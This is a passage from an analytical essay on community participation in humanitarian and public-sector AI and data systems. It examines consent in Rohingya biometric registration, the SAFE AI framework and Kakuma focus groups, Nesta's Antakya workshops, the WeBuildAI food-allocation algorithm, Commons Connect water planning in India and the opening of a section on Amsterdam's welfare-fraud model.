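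In August 2026, Myanmar's military-backed government announced that it had checked the 828,824 names on Bangladesh's lists and confirmed 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, according to ARY News' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (2026). UNHCR had hoped for this kind of recognition, although being a former resident is not the same as being a citizen. The government also alleged that 4,241 people on the lists had taken part in terrorist activities, much as the strikers had feared in 2018. It may have based these allegations on its own records, but it learned from Bangladesh's lists that the people it accused were in the camps. Myanmar said that repatriation would begin only when Rakhine was more stable, and that attempts in 2018 and 2019 had brought nobody back.

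### Agreement when food depends on it

Refugees at a registration centre could not realistically refuse to register, since they were told in the Internews bulletin that everyone had to have the new card and that it would be the basis for any assistance. They could officially refuse to let Bangladesh share their data with Myanmar, but the same officer dealt with both matters in a single interview, and refugees had good reason not to annoy whoever issued the card. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Zara Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric registration might make refugees believe that aid depended on handing over their data.

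In two hypothetical camps of 1,000 families each, 900 families in the first want their data shared with Myanmar, but only 100 in the second do. Every family in both camps believes that refusing could mean losing the card and therefore its food. All 2,000 families agree to share their data, so the two camps' records are identical and nobody could tell from them in which camp most families wanted this.

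The belief has this effect even if it is false. UNHCR may well have given the same aid to families who refused, but a policy of doing so makes consent free only if people know about it and trust it. Taslima's family registered in July 2019. She said officials had told them that without the card they would lose their rations and their place in the camp, "so we had no choice." The rise from 27,000 registrations at the time of the strike to more than 500,000 the following August is therefore very weak evidence that opposition had faded.

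Refusal is much better evidence, because a person who turns down a card at the risk of losing food must object strongly. The strike was likewise informative, because people gave up work and closed their shops to take part.

Refugees could also refuse to return to Myanmar, and these refusals affected what happened. In November 2018, none of the first 2,200 people approved for return came to the border, and Bangladesh abandoned the attempt. UNHCR interviewed people whom Myanmar had cleared, and almost all of them said they did not want to go. Returning people who openly refused would have required force, which sending their data did not.

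UNHCR's handbook on voluntary repatriation warns staff never to link registration directly with signing up to return, because refugees may think they must sign up to get help. UNHCR replied that the rule did not apply, since it was only helping to establish who was eligible to return. But a family faces the same pressure whether it is asked about returning or about sharing data. Human Rights Watch proposed asking for consent to share data for repatriation in a separate exercise, and letting people withdraw that consent later. A family that already had its card could then have refused with less to fear.

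### Food refusals in Uganda

The World Food Programme (WFP) also required biometric identification for food aid in Uganda. According to Ragnet (2024), in *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems*, WFP's SCOPE system had trouble reading the fingerprints of elderly people and people whose hands were worn from manual labour, so some refugees in the Bidi Bidi settlement went without food. Ragnet argues that consulting the community might have revealed the problem sooner, but does not say how many people it affected or whether WFP fixed it.

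Fieldwork in another settlement, Palabek, found a different fault in WFP's biometric food checks. Ogeno (2019) reported in *The Biometrically Verified Food Distribution (BVFD) Challenge* that in October 2018, staff turned away 80 of the 996 households in one zone because the database did not yet include them. Others missed out because the rules barred children under 14 from collecting food, which was especially hard on single mothers who could not leave work or younger children to queue. Ogeno recommended updating the database more promptly and lowering the minimum age to five.

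An iris scan can identify people whose fingerprints are worn, and WFP's country director said in The Independent (Uganda)'s *Uganda's ghost refugees* that refugees could be identified by either method. However, the checks in Palabek had included eye scans since WFP and UNHCR introduced them in 2018, so there is no reason to credit this option to refugees' complaints. The age limit was among the most common complaints at UNHCR's desk in the settlement, so the agencies had the objection on record, which is the second link. Neither Ragnet nor Ogeno reports any resulting change.

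## Consultations in Kakuma refugee camp and earthquake-hit Antakya

Refugees in Bangladesh and Uganda complained about identity systems that already controlled their access to food. In late 2024, two British organisations asked people in crises about AI without waiting for complaints. In November, Nesta asked earthquake survivors in Antakya, Türkiye, about a tool that finds damaged buildings in satellite images. Their opinions went into a prototype safety label for the tool. In December, CDAC Network, an alliance of organisations that promotes trustworthy information in crises, discussed humanitarian AI in general with refugees in Kakuma, Kenya, whose opinions went into a governance framework for aid agencies.

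### Focus groups in Kakuma

Kakuma is a refugee camp in northern Kenya, next to the Kalobeyei settlement. CDAC worked there with FilmAid Kenya, a media charity that had spent years building relationships in the camp. Starting on 4 December, the two organisations and trained local facilitators held focus groups with 193 people, according to *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the governance framework that drew on the discussions. CDAC Network's 2025 policy brief on the exercise, *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities*, calls it a pilot.

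McElhinney reports in *Community-in-the-loop* that the refugees talked about trust, accountability and who bears the consequences when systems fail. These are questions about how agencies should govern AI, and the framework's account of the fieldwork names no tool that participants could accept or reject. One participant said that refugees needed a part in decisions because "we refugees are the ones affected". Another wanted AI to contain cultural information "so that it can follow the guidelines of the community".

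A developer could act on the request for cultural information only after asking more questions. Kakuma houses people from several countries, so the developer would need to know whose guidelines the participant meant, and what an AI system had said or might say that broke them. The comment about decisions is easier to interpret because it is a request for a role in making them, not for a particular behaviour.

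The fieldwork also found that organisations had sometimes consulted communities and then ignored their views. People still wanted to take part. CDAC Network's *Why community engagement is the smart strategy for AI in humanitarian response* reports on a talk by Helen McElhinney, its executive director, about a consultation in Kakuma. Young people there had been eager to discuss how technology affected their lives, although the organisers had to work out how to explain the main ideas and trade-offs.

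### Power or understanding

McElhinney and colleagues write that the Kakuma fieldwork confirmed unequal power as a cause of participation washing, both between people who receive aid and those who provide it, and between technical experts and people with lived experience. In their view, engagement that leaves these inequalities alone reinforces them. They reject the explanation that people have little influence over AI because they don't understand it, which would mean agencies could solve the problem with training. The framework also cites the academic paper on the fieldwork, *From experimentation to engagement* by Suge and colleagues (2026), on why agencies have so often failed to answer to the people they serve. Agencies have made token gestures, faced no consequences for breaking their commitments, and reduced participation to consultation without influence.

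Donors and AI companies in turn have power over the agencies. According to the framework, a donor's signals or a supplier's sales pitch can push an agency to "do something with AI" before it has found a problem that needs it. Once the agency has signed a contract, the supplier may update the model in ways the agency cannot see, leaving the agency accountable for decisions influenced by a system it cannot inspect.

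Suppose refugees tell an agency that its chatbot has begun to mistranslate warnings about a medicine, and the agency agrees to restore the previous version. If the agency's contract gives it no right to reverse an update, the chatbot will go on mistranslating the warnings. Teaching the refugees how chatbots work would not help, because they have already found the fault and persuaded the agency. Under the framework, agencies should therefore secure the right to audit a system, and to pause or reverse updates, before they sign a contract. If a supplier refuses the minimum terms, the agency should not sign.

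This is a convincing account of how a request can fail, and focus groups can establish that people remember being ignored, but they cannot show that power matters more than understanding. To compare the two obstacles, researchers could give some groups more training and others a binding vote, then see whose requests agencies carried out. CDAC already believed that power mattered more before it went to Kakuma. Its mission includes shifting decision-making power towards people in crises, and two days before the fieldwork began it held a public forum in Nairobi called "Data, power and participation". The refugees' comments agreed with this view, so they are weak evidence that the refugees influenced CDAC.

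In the framework's companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tell agencies to run workshops on how AI works and where it fails, because communities cannot exercise authority over a system they have had no chance to understand.

Who asks the questions also matters. Refugees who depend on an agency for food may not want to criticise it, as the registration interviews in Bangladesh showed. FilmAid's long presence in Kakuma probably made people more willing to speak openly. McElhinney and colleagues say that the exercise was possible only because of this earlier work, and that AI co-design without it "has little to build on". An agency that ran the same focus groups in a camp where nobody knew the organisers might hear much less.

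### What the SAFE AI framework took from Kakuma

CDAC developed the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI) with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. They published it in May 2026, with British government funding. The framework guides agencies through every stage from defining a problem to shutting a system down, and it requires more community involvement as the risk to people rises.

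| Tier | Kind of AI use | Involvement of affected communities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly internal, easily reversed, with no direct influence on decisions about people | Staff should know the co-design guidance |
| 2 | Influences priorities, targeting or operations, with human oversight | Targeted co-design |
| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Full co-design is mandatory |

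Several of the rules correspond to what the organisers learned in Kakuma. Agencies had ignored people before, so the framework counts early engagement as meaningful only if it has proper resources, brings out disagreement and can end in a decision not to use AI. The framework also recommends that agencies budget for sustained engagement and use their existing feedback channels, because the pilot depended on long relationships. The companion volume adds that agencies should pay participants, and that co-design that relies on unpaid labour is another form of participation washing. McElhinney also credits the refugees with challenging assumptions about neutrality and about who bears the risks of AI, but does not link this to a particular rule.

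It is hard to tell how many of these rules the framework would have contained anyway. Its authors say that the draft they presented in March 2025 differed materially from the published version, but both came after the fieldwork, so comparing them would not isolate the refugees' influence. A draft from before December 2024 would be more useful for comparison. They also consulted many other people, including aid workers, local organisations and AI specialists. About 90 people from more than 30 institutions attended the March 2025 meeting alone. The framework's list of later consultations doesn't include a second round in Kakuma, where the refugees could have said whether the text reflected what they meant.

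The two volumes also differ on who can stop a system. The companion volume says communities should have authority "to require the system to pause or stop". The main framework says the agency's accountable senior owner "holds decision-making authority for all outcome types", which include pausing a system and shutting it down. If residents wanted to end a project and the senior owner wanted to continue it, each side could cite SAFE AI. The companion volume also leaves agencies to define how much control communities have and to state which decisions the agencies cannot share.

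SAFE AI would not settle the dispute, because it creates no binding obligations. Agencies that adopt it monitor their own systems and approve their own deployments. They record their decisions, risks and consultations on a Transparency Card, which they should publish before a system goes live. The authors plan a second phase in which an independent body would audit these records, but the sector had no such body when they published the framework. They also urge donors to make compliance a condition of their grants. A refugee in Kakuma could then cite a rule that the agency had to follow to keep its funding.

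The framework defines participation washing as any consultation in which communities do not hold real decision-making authority. This includes the Kakuma exercise, because the refugees gave their views but the named authors kept the final editorial judgement. Under the narrower definition, the input must also have had no influence, so the exercise would not count if the refugees' comments shaped the text. The framework's definition is useful as a goal for agencies, but it puts a consultation that changed a decision in the same category as one whose results nobody read.

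### Judging a damage-assessment tool in Antakya

Nesta's consultation in Antakya was smaller and more specific. More than 80 per cent of the city's buildings reportedly collapsed in earthquakes in early 2023. The Red Cross has developed Automated Damage Assessment (ADA), which uses satellite images to identify damaged buildings after a disaster. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes two workshops in which 24 residents considered whether aid agencies should use ADA in their area.

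Nesta based the workshops on deliberative polling, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before they give their opinions. A local facilitator led the sessions. Residents watched short animations about how agencies currently assess damage, what AI is, how ADA works, what its limitations are and which safety measures might help. Between the animations, they discussed the tool, drawing on their experience of the earthquakes. They also asked experts questions and voted in polls.

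ADA could make assessments faster and less dangerous for the people doing them. The main risk was that it would underestimate the damage in some places, so aid would go to the wrong people. After weighing these up, 92 per cent of the participants were positive about using the tool in future operations in their area. They wanted agencies to train staff and set up continuous monitoring of the tool's impact first. Checking the results was also among their top priorities.

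The residents compared ADA with the existing process rather than with a perfect tool, as Red Cross staff and volunteers in Nepal and Cameroon had done with Nesta's earlier prototypes. One participant observed that a large earthquake deeply affects the people who assess the damage, which could make them less accurate. Many responders in Antakya were local people who had suffered in the disaster themselves. This is a good reason to consider an automated tool, but testing whether ADA is more accurate would require comparing both its results and the human assessments with careful inspections of the same buildings.

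The residents' top two safeguards could both change what happens to a family without changing the model. Imagine a town of 1,000 buildings, 500 of them damaged. The tool correctly identifies 400 and classifies the other 600 as sound, so the owners of 100 damaged buildings get no help. An agency that monitors the tool's impact sends inspectors to 60 of the 600, and they find 10 damaged. The agency can now estimate that the tool missed about 100 buildings, inspect the rest of the 600, and get aid to the owners it missed. Staff with proper training would know to do this before sending out any money.

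### What 24 residents can show

If all 24 participants voted, 92 per cent was 22 people. Even if Nesta had chosen them at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for support among the city's residents would run from about 74 to 98 per cent. Nesta describes the group as diverse, which does not mean it was chosen at random. People who agree to spend hours discussing an AI tool may also be more interested in it than their neighbours are. The vote shows that most of this group supported the tool after learning about it.

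The poll question may have encouraged agreement. Nesta says that participants were positive about using the tool "to improve future response operations". If the poll used similar wording, it asked earthquake survivors about a tool and its benefit together, much as officials in New Haven asked residents whether they were for a health clinic. The ranking of safeguards is more informative, because participants had to put some measures below others. But an animation had already introduced possible safety measures, so participants may mostly have been choosing among measures suggested to them.

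Small groups are better at finding problems than at measuring opinion. If a fault in the tool would affect 1 household in 20, a random group of 24 residents has a 71 per cent chance of including someone from such a household. If it would affect 1 household in 100, the chance is only 21 per cent, though it rises to 86 per cent with 193 people, as in Kakuma. The chance of hearing about the fault is lower than these figures, because the person must also recognise the problem and feel able to mention it. An agency that wants to hear about rarer problems should seek out the people most likely to have them, such as families in buildings that are hard to see from above.

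Nesta drew a more modest conclusion from the workshops, that communities can be involved in complex decisions about technology. Aid agencies had often told Nesta that this was too difficult, or expected that "communities will say no". A small sample supports Nesta's conclusion well, because a few counterexamples are enough to disprove a claim that something cannot be done. One participant with a primary-school education had never had the chance to learn what AI was, but felt able to explain it to others after the workshop. This also supports the argument from Kakuma that a lack of understanding is not the main obstacle, at least when people have animations, experts and a specific tool to discuss.

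### The AI Safety Label

Nesta used the results to make a prototype AI Safety Label for ADA in southern Türkiye. Nesta had been exploring the idea since August 2024, partly because many aid workers lacked guidance. In its research with Sphere, an organisation that sets humanitarian standards, 57 per cent of humanitarians either had no guidance on responsible AI in their organisations or did not know of any. A label could help staff without technical training decide whether to use a tool.

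The label is designed to combine a technical review, an assessment of whether the organisation can run the tool responsibly, and community feedback. The prototype summarises which risks the residents found acceptable and which safeguards they wanted, and recommends whether agencies should use the tool. It also reports a technical evaluation by the Red Cross, which developed ADA. Nesta wants the label to offer independent assurance, so a finished label would need a separate body to test the tool.

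Nesta also asked humanitarians about the idea. All agreed that the sector badly needed practical guidance and that accountability to communities was important. But they could not imagine their organisations signing up to the label without strong endorsement from donors, or pilots led by large humanitarian organisations. Their answer fits McElhinney and colleagues' argument about power. Residents had made a clear recommendation after careful discussion, but its effect still depended on funders and large agencies that had not attended the workshops.

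### Who had to respond

In Kakuma, the open decision was what to put in the framework, and CDAC could act on what it heard because it was one of the organisations writing the text. It asked people for their views and published some of them, so the first two links in the chain are in place. The third link, a changed decision, is plausible but hard to confirm without an earlier draft. The fourth would require an agency to change a system because of a rule the refugees had influenced. The framework describes the exercise as "a structured pilot, not a deployment", so there was no system in Kakuma whose behaviour could have changed.

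The Antakya workshops discussed a real tool, ADA, but the Red Cross had already built it. Residents could influence whether and how agencies used ADA, but it was too late for them to say whether they needed such a tool. SAFE AI warns against this timing because people who join at the testing stage can only validate decisions that others have made. Nesta's account names no agency that was about to decide whether to use ADA in Antakya or had promised to follow the residents' advice. Nesta asked residents for their views and recorded their answers. The label was Nesta's own document, so producing it did not change any agency's decision, and Nesta reports no change to ADA or to how the Red Cross uses it.

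Even if the Red Cross later trained its staff and monitored the tool's impact, the residents' input might not be the reason, because any careful agency would consider both measures. Other agencies face the same choices, since UNHCR's *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026) lists assessing damaged buildings among the agency's own uses of AI.

Three months after the Kakuma fieldwork, participants at the SAFE AI project's meeting at Britain's foreign ministry discussed how to avoid tokenism. In *SAFE AI Roundtable*, Davies (2025) proposed testing impact by whether the people meant to benefit from a change can describe it. If they can't, Davies argued, we should question whether their participation was meaningful. Neither the framework nor Nesta's account reports that anyone went back to ask the people consulted whether they could describe a change.

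Davies also pointed out that people affected by humanitarian AI had stories that would have transformed the discussion, but nobody present was telling those stories. Agencies with little money might do better to bring a few people with relevant experience into decision-making meetings than to consult large numbers elsewhere. Davies also suggested letting members of the public formally review project plans and accept or reject them. The 24 Antakya residents would have been more than enough for such a panel, and the Red Cross would have needed their approval before using the tool.

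## Allocation tools shaped by their users in Pittsburgh and rural India

In Pittsburgh, people who gave, delivered and received surplus food set the priorities of an allocation algorithm. In rural India, villagers add to the maps in a water-planning tool and can overrule them. In both projects, people's judgements feed directly into what the software recommends, whereas the residents of Antakya judged a tool that the Red Cross had already built.

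412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity that takes food nearing its expiry date from shops and caterers. Volunteers drive it to recipient organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whoever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save the dispatchers work and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers. The staff were unsure how the algorithm should balance need against distance.

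Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put this decision to 23 participants over a year: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen completed every session.

The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers reasoned that these people knew little about how deliveries worked, and for privacy reasons the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The algorithm decides what these organisations receive, so both the organisations and the families they feed belong to the affected community.

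### How participants built their models

In an earlier study, the researchers had asked people involved with the charity what makes an allocation fair. They kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the number of people a recipient serves, its recent donations, the time since its last donation, and the income, poverty rate and access to food in its clients' neighbourhood. Participants then worked through four sessions.

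1. They answered 40 to 50 questions that each described two possible recipients and asked which should get the donation. Software used the answers to train a model of each person's priorities.
2. They wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then tested the rules on a few more pairs. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their first model.
3. They compared the two models. A researcher showed them graphs of both and went through every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the trained model and five chose their own rules.
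4. They tried the combined tool on a laptop and saw how their priorities differed from those of other groups.

The trained model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding up the results. The score is μ(x) = β · x, where x lists the recipient's factors and β lists a given person's weights. In the model, the person's judgements vary randomly around this score, so the person usually, but not always, picks the recipient with the higher score. The software looks for the weights that best explain the person's answers.

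On 50 new questions, the trained models matched their owners' answers 83 per cent of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The trained models' scores ranged from 56 per cent for one volunteer to 94 per cent for a food pantry employee.

### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The tool combines the rankings by Borda count, a voting method that gives each recipient points for its position in each ranking. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

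In this invented example, each voter's model starts from the poverty rate in a recipient's neighbourhood and subtracts a penalty for every minute of driving. The dispatcher subtracts 4 per minute, the volunteer 1.5, and the manager of another recipient organisation 0.5.

| | Shelter | Youth club | Food pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Drive | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
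| Dispatcher's score | −10 (2 points) | −40 (1 point) | −50 (0 points) |
| Manager's score | 7.5 (0 points) | 12.5 (1 point) | 37.5 (2 points) |
| Volunteer's score | 2.5 (1 point) | −2.5 (0 points) | 12.5 (2 points) |
| Total with equal votes | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Total with 46, 24 and 19 votes | **111** | 70 | 86 |

With equal votes, the pantry wins. The last row uses the share of votes that the Pittsburgh participants thought each group should have: on average, 46 per cent for the charity's staff, 24 per cent for recipient organisations, 19 per cent for volunteers and 11 per cent for donors. The example leaves out donors. With the other three groups' votes weighted this way, the shelter wins, although the manager ranked it last.

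Nearly all the participants wanted staff to have the most votes because staff knew the whole operation. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each recipient organisation. The participants therefore influenced the algorithm both through their own models and by deciding whose models should count most.

The researchers chose Borda count partly because the models only estimate what people want. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves that Borda count's result is likely to stay the same when the estimated preferences contain errors, which is not true of a large family of rules based on majority votes between pairs of options. Borda count adds points, so support from some voters can make up for strong opposition from others. The group-aware consensus behind Anthropic's publicly written constitution prevents this by multiplying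 agreement across groups.

The tool shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, and the dispatcher decides. Often none of the twelve was any group's first choice.

### A simulated shift towards poorer areas

Lee and colleagues tested the combined models on 1,760 donations that the charity handled between March and August 2018. They compared the algorithm's choices with those the dispatchers had made.

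| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Lack of access to food, from 0 (normal) to 2 (extremely low access) | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

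In a simulation, the algorithm sent more food than the dispatchers had to poorer areas with less access to food, and over slightly shorter distances. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not take the type of food on offer, but not those that would have missed the call or said no. The dispatchers' records show where food went after any missed calls and refusals, so the algorithm's distances may be longer in practice.

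The researchers also simulated choosing recipients at random, which helps show what the participants' priorities contributed. On the Gini index, where 0 means every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means one recipient gets them all, the dispatchers scored 68, the algorithm 42 and random choice 32. Donations could therefore be spread more evenly without knowing anyone's values. But the shift towards poorer areas depended on the models, because random choice ignores poverty.

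The charity may not have needed participation to get this result. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) also developed a matching algorithm from 412 Food Rescue's data and reported that it greatly improved fairness, and their summary mentions no voting by the people involved. A better test of participation would compare the full vote with a vote by the three staff models alone. The two might differ, because staff gave most weight to travel time and the time since a recipient's last donation, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives but began to doubt this after seeing their models.

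### The tool that dispatchers use

Lee and colleagues built their tool into the charity's existing software and described using it in the field as their next step, but there is no public record that they did so. The *Current Projects* page of Lee's laboratory at UT Austin lists ways to scale up the framework as ongoing research. 412 Food Rescue was willing to adopt other academic work. According to *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, it followed researchers' recommendations on when to notify volunteers about deliveries.

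A related tool did reach the dispatchers. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) describes Suggested Nonprofits, part of a software platform used by food-rescue charities including 412 Food Rescue. The tool grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. It removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then gives priority to those that are nearby or have waited longest. The organisation's account does not mention personal models or votes.

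412 Food Rescue's staff had weighted distance and waiting time most heavily. One volunteer in the study had cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and worried that staff gave these factors too little weight. Suggested Nonprofits uses none of the three. Food Rescue Hero says it omits data on food insecurity because some of the areas it serves do not measure it consistently. Still, dispatchers in Pittsburgh now see rankings that reflect the staff's priorities more closely than the volunteer's.

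Suggested Nonprofits may have spread donations more widely. A dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue said it had helped staff send food to "newer or underserved nonprofits". In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge reports that deliveries to the quarter of recipients who get the fewest have doubled across the whole network since the launch.

This figure is hard to interpret, because organisations tend to recover from an unusually quiet period anyway. If 100 pantries each average two deliveries a month, with some variation due to chance, the 25 with the fewest in March will mostly have had one or none. Those 25 will average two in April even if nobody changes anything. Ridge doesn't say how Food Rescue Hero measured the increase or whether it allowed for this effect.

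The chain for *WeBuildAI* therefore holds only through the fourth link, where participants' priorities became working code. Suggested Nonprofits changed what dispatchers see in real use, but the evidence connects it to the research partnership in general, not to the priorities the 23 participants expressed.

### Would people endorse the results?

Participants' answers depended partly on how the researchers asked, so measuring how accurately a model matches them cannot settle which answers express what a person really wants. One of the charity's staff thought about daily operations and put travel time first when she chose between pairs of recipients, but she favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the trained model as more realistic, although she liked how the rules pushed her beyond operational thinking. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his rules, which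 matched only 76 per cent of his answers, over his trained model, which matched 90 per cent, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

*Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) points out that nobody can measure preferences directly, and that people may misstate them to influence the result or to make a good impression. Lee and colleagues consider attempts to influence the result unlikely in Pittsburgh, because each model affects so many unpredictable decisions that participants could hardly use it to steer food to themselves. Trying to make a good impression seems more likely, since participants explained their choices aloud to a researcher and may have wanted to sound generous.

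People can also stand by their individual preferences but dislike the combined result. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) describes how San Francisco began using an algorithm in 2011 to assign children to schools based on families' ranked lists. The city hoped for more diverse schools and fairer access to good ones. By 2018, families were widely dissatisfied and the school board had voted to redesign the system. Schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice, yet many parents firmly defended their lists.

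The lists also left out what some families wanted most. A council of African American parents asked for better programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but families could only rank existing schools. Parents without a car or a school bus could not realistically choose a distant school, so their lists reflected what they could reach as well as what they liked.

*WeBuildAI* anticipated part of this problem. It expected participants' views to develop during the process, so it had them alternate between working through examples and writing rules, then look at where their models went wrong. One volunteer had favoured larger organisations in some answers and smaller ones in others, and decided while writing rules that size should not matter. Participants also saw the tool's recommendations, and almost all were glad that a dispatcher would make the final decision.

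The session in which participants checked and chose their models was a good safeguard against hasty or inconsistent responses, at least for the 15 who finished. But the final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of eight people who had left before that session.

It does less to address the problem in San Francisco, because participants judged recommendations for one donation at a time, and Lee and colleagues don't report showing them the citywide effects. A fuller test would have let participants compare the poverty rates, distances and busiest recipients under several sets of votes, then change their models.

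In 2014, San Francisco officials were considering whether to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. Matt Kasman, a doctoral student, showed them simulations in which the change made access to good schools less equal, and they rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have such tools too. They accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power, and they cite the Pittsburgh project as an example. But the people who needed the food, who had the most at stake in Pittsburgh, had no model in the vote.

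### What villagers can change in Commons Connect

Commons Connect helps villages in India plan wells, ponds and small dams, and lets people discuss the results before they make a request. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino studied it through interviews, group discussions and field visits between April and November 2025 for *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (2026). A non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi developed the tool and was testing it in villages with local charities at the time. Smallholding farmers take part in the planning, but the main users are "landscape stewards", community members whom the charities train to run the tool.

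At the time of the fieldwork, villages got most of their money for such works from a national scheme that guarantees rural employment. Planning had often gone badly. CoRE Stack's *Enhancing Water Security in Rural India with Digital Tools*, the developers' own account, describes a dam built too high on a slope and wells dug where they filled too slowly for irrigation. In Mohanpur, in Bihar, wealthier groups often got the water works while marginalised groups went without.

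The tool uses machine learning on satellite and environmental data to map ponds and other surface water and show how many crops each area grows in a year. It estimates rainfall, runoff, evaporation and changes in groundwater for each small drainage area. Another layer rates how well water would soak into the ground in each place, which helps people decide where to put a new pond or dam.

Villagers add information that satellites cannot capture. They mark their settlements and wells, say who owns or uses each well, and report which need repair. They also give each household's caste, income and livelihoods. One steward described a settlement where 10 of the 12 wells belonged to groups known officially as Other Backward Classes and only two to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, who are among India's most excluded communities. The steward used this comparison to ask how access could become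 more equal. Without the ownership information, a map of the 12 wells might suggest that the village has plenty of water.

Villagers then propose new works, and the tool compiles the proposals into a detailed project report. The village meeting and then the elected local council consider the report, and a higher office allocates the money. Villagers can therefore change the tool's data and output, but there is no sign that their corrections retrain the algorithms that analyze the satellite images.

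They can also overrule the tool. One steward estimated that the tool was wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and said that stewards then followed the villagers because "They know their village much better." A charity worker said that a technical reason was not enough to reject a request. Letting villagers overrule the tool protects them from an official who uses a faulty map to refuse them a well. It could also allow more badly placed wells, which the developers built the tool to prevent. A sensible compromise would be to inspect the site when the villagers and the map disagree, as one charity had taught its staff to do with an earlier tool.

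### Caste and control over the final decision

Commons Connect changed who took part in planning. People from lower castes often lived far from the centre of the village and stayed away from its meetings, which more powerful residents dominated. With Commons Connect, stewards visited each settlement separately to collect information and hear requests, so residents who would not have spoken in front of officials could speak closer to home. The stewards also learned to prepare plans, which experts had previously done.

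A charity could have held these separate meetings with a paper map, and Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have contributed less than the meetings and training. The tool adds a digital record of what each community requested and evidence that people can take to the council. The developers hope the record will make it harder for officials to ignore people.

The stewards tend to be better educated than their neighbours and have more contact with institutions, and even they needed help to read some of the graphs. The tool worked in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada and English, but in November 2025 it still produced the project report only in English. A farmer who described a broken well in her own language might therefore be unable to check whether the report mentioned it.

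The study's evidence has a similar gap. The researchers say they learned about marginalised people's views mainly through stewards and staff, although 25 of the 58 participants were community members who were neither. The charities also organised the visits, so the researchers may have seen the villages where the pilots went best.

In these pilots, villagers' input changed what a tool produced in real use, so the chain reaches the fifth link for the tool's maps and reports. It is much less clear whether anyone got more water. Powerful residents could still influence the village meeting, and the council and higher office kept control over approvals and money. Ganapathy and colleagues do not report how many of the proposed works officials funded, and they say their findings are not conclusive evidence of greater equity. Researchers could use the tool's records to find out, by comparing what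 each settlement asked for with what officials later paid to build.

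## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the advice of welfare recipients

An advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates asked Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check, an algorithm the city had developed to pick out welfare applications to investigate. This request went further than rejecting a single recommendation, which villagers who use Commons Connect can do while continuing to use the tool. City officials changed Smart Check in response to some of the objections, tried it on real applicants, and stopped using it 20 months after the advisory body had asked them to.

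Outsiders know a lot about Smart Check because the city gave several versions of it to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and its partners MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from releasing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals. The partners told the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

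### Why the city wanted a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

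The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Missed errors can also hurt applicants, because the city later reclaims overpayments. Officials projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

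Officials also knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How Smart Check scored applicants

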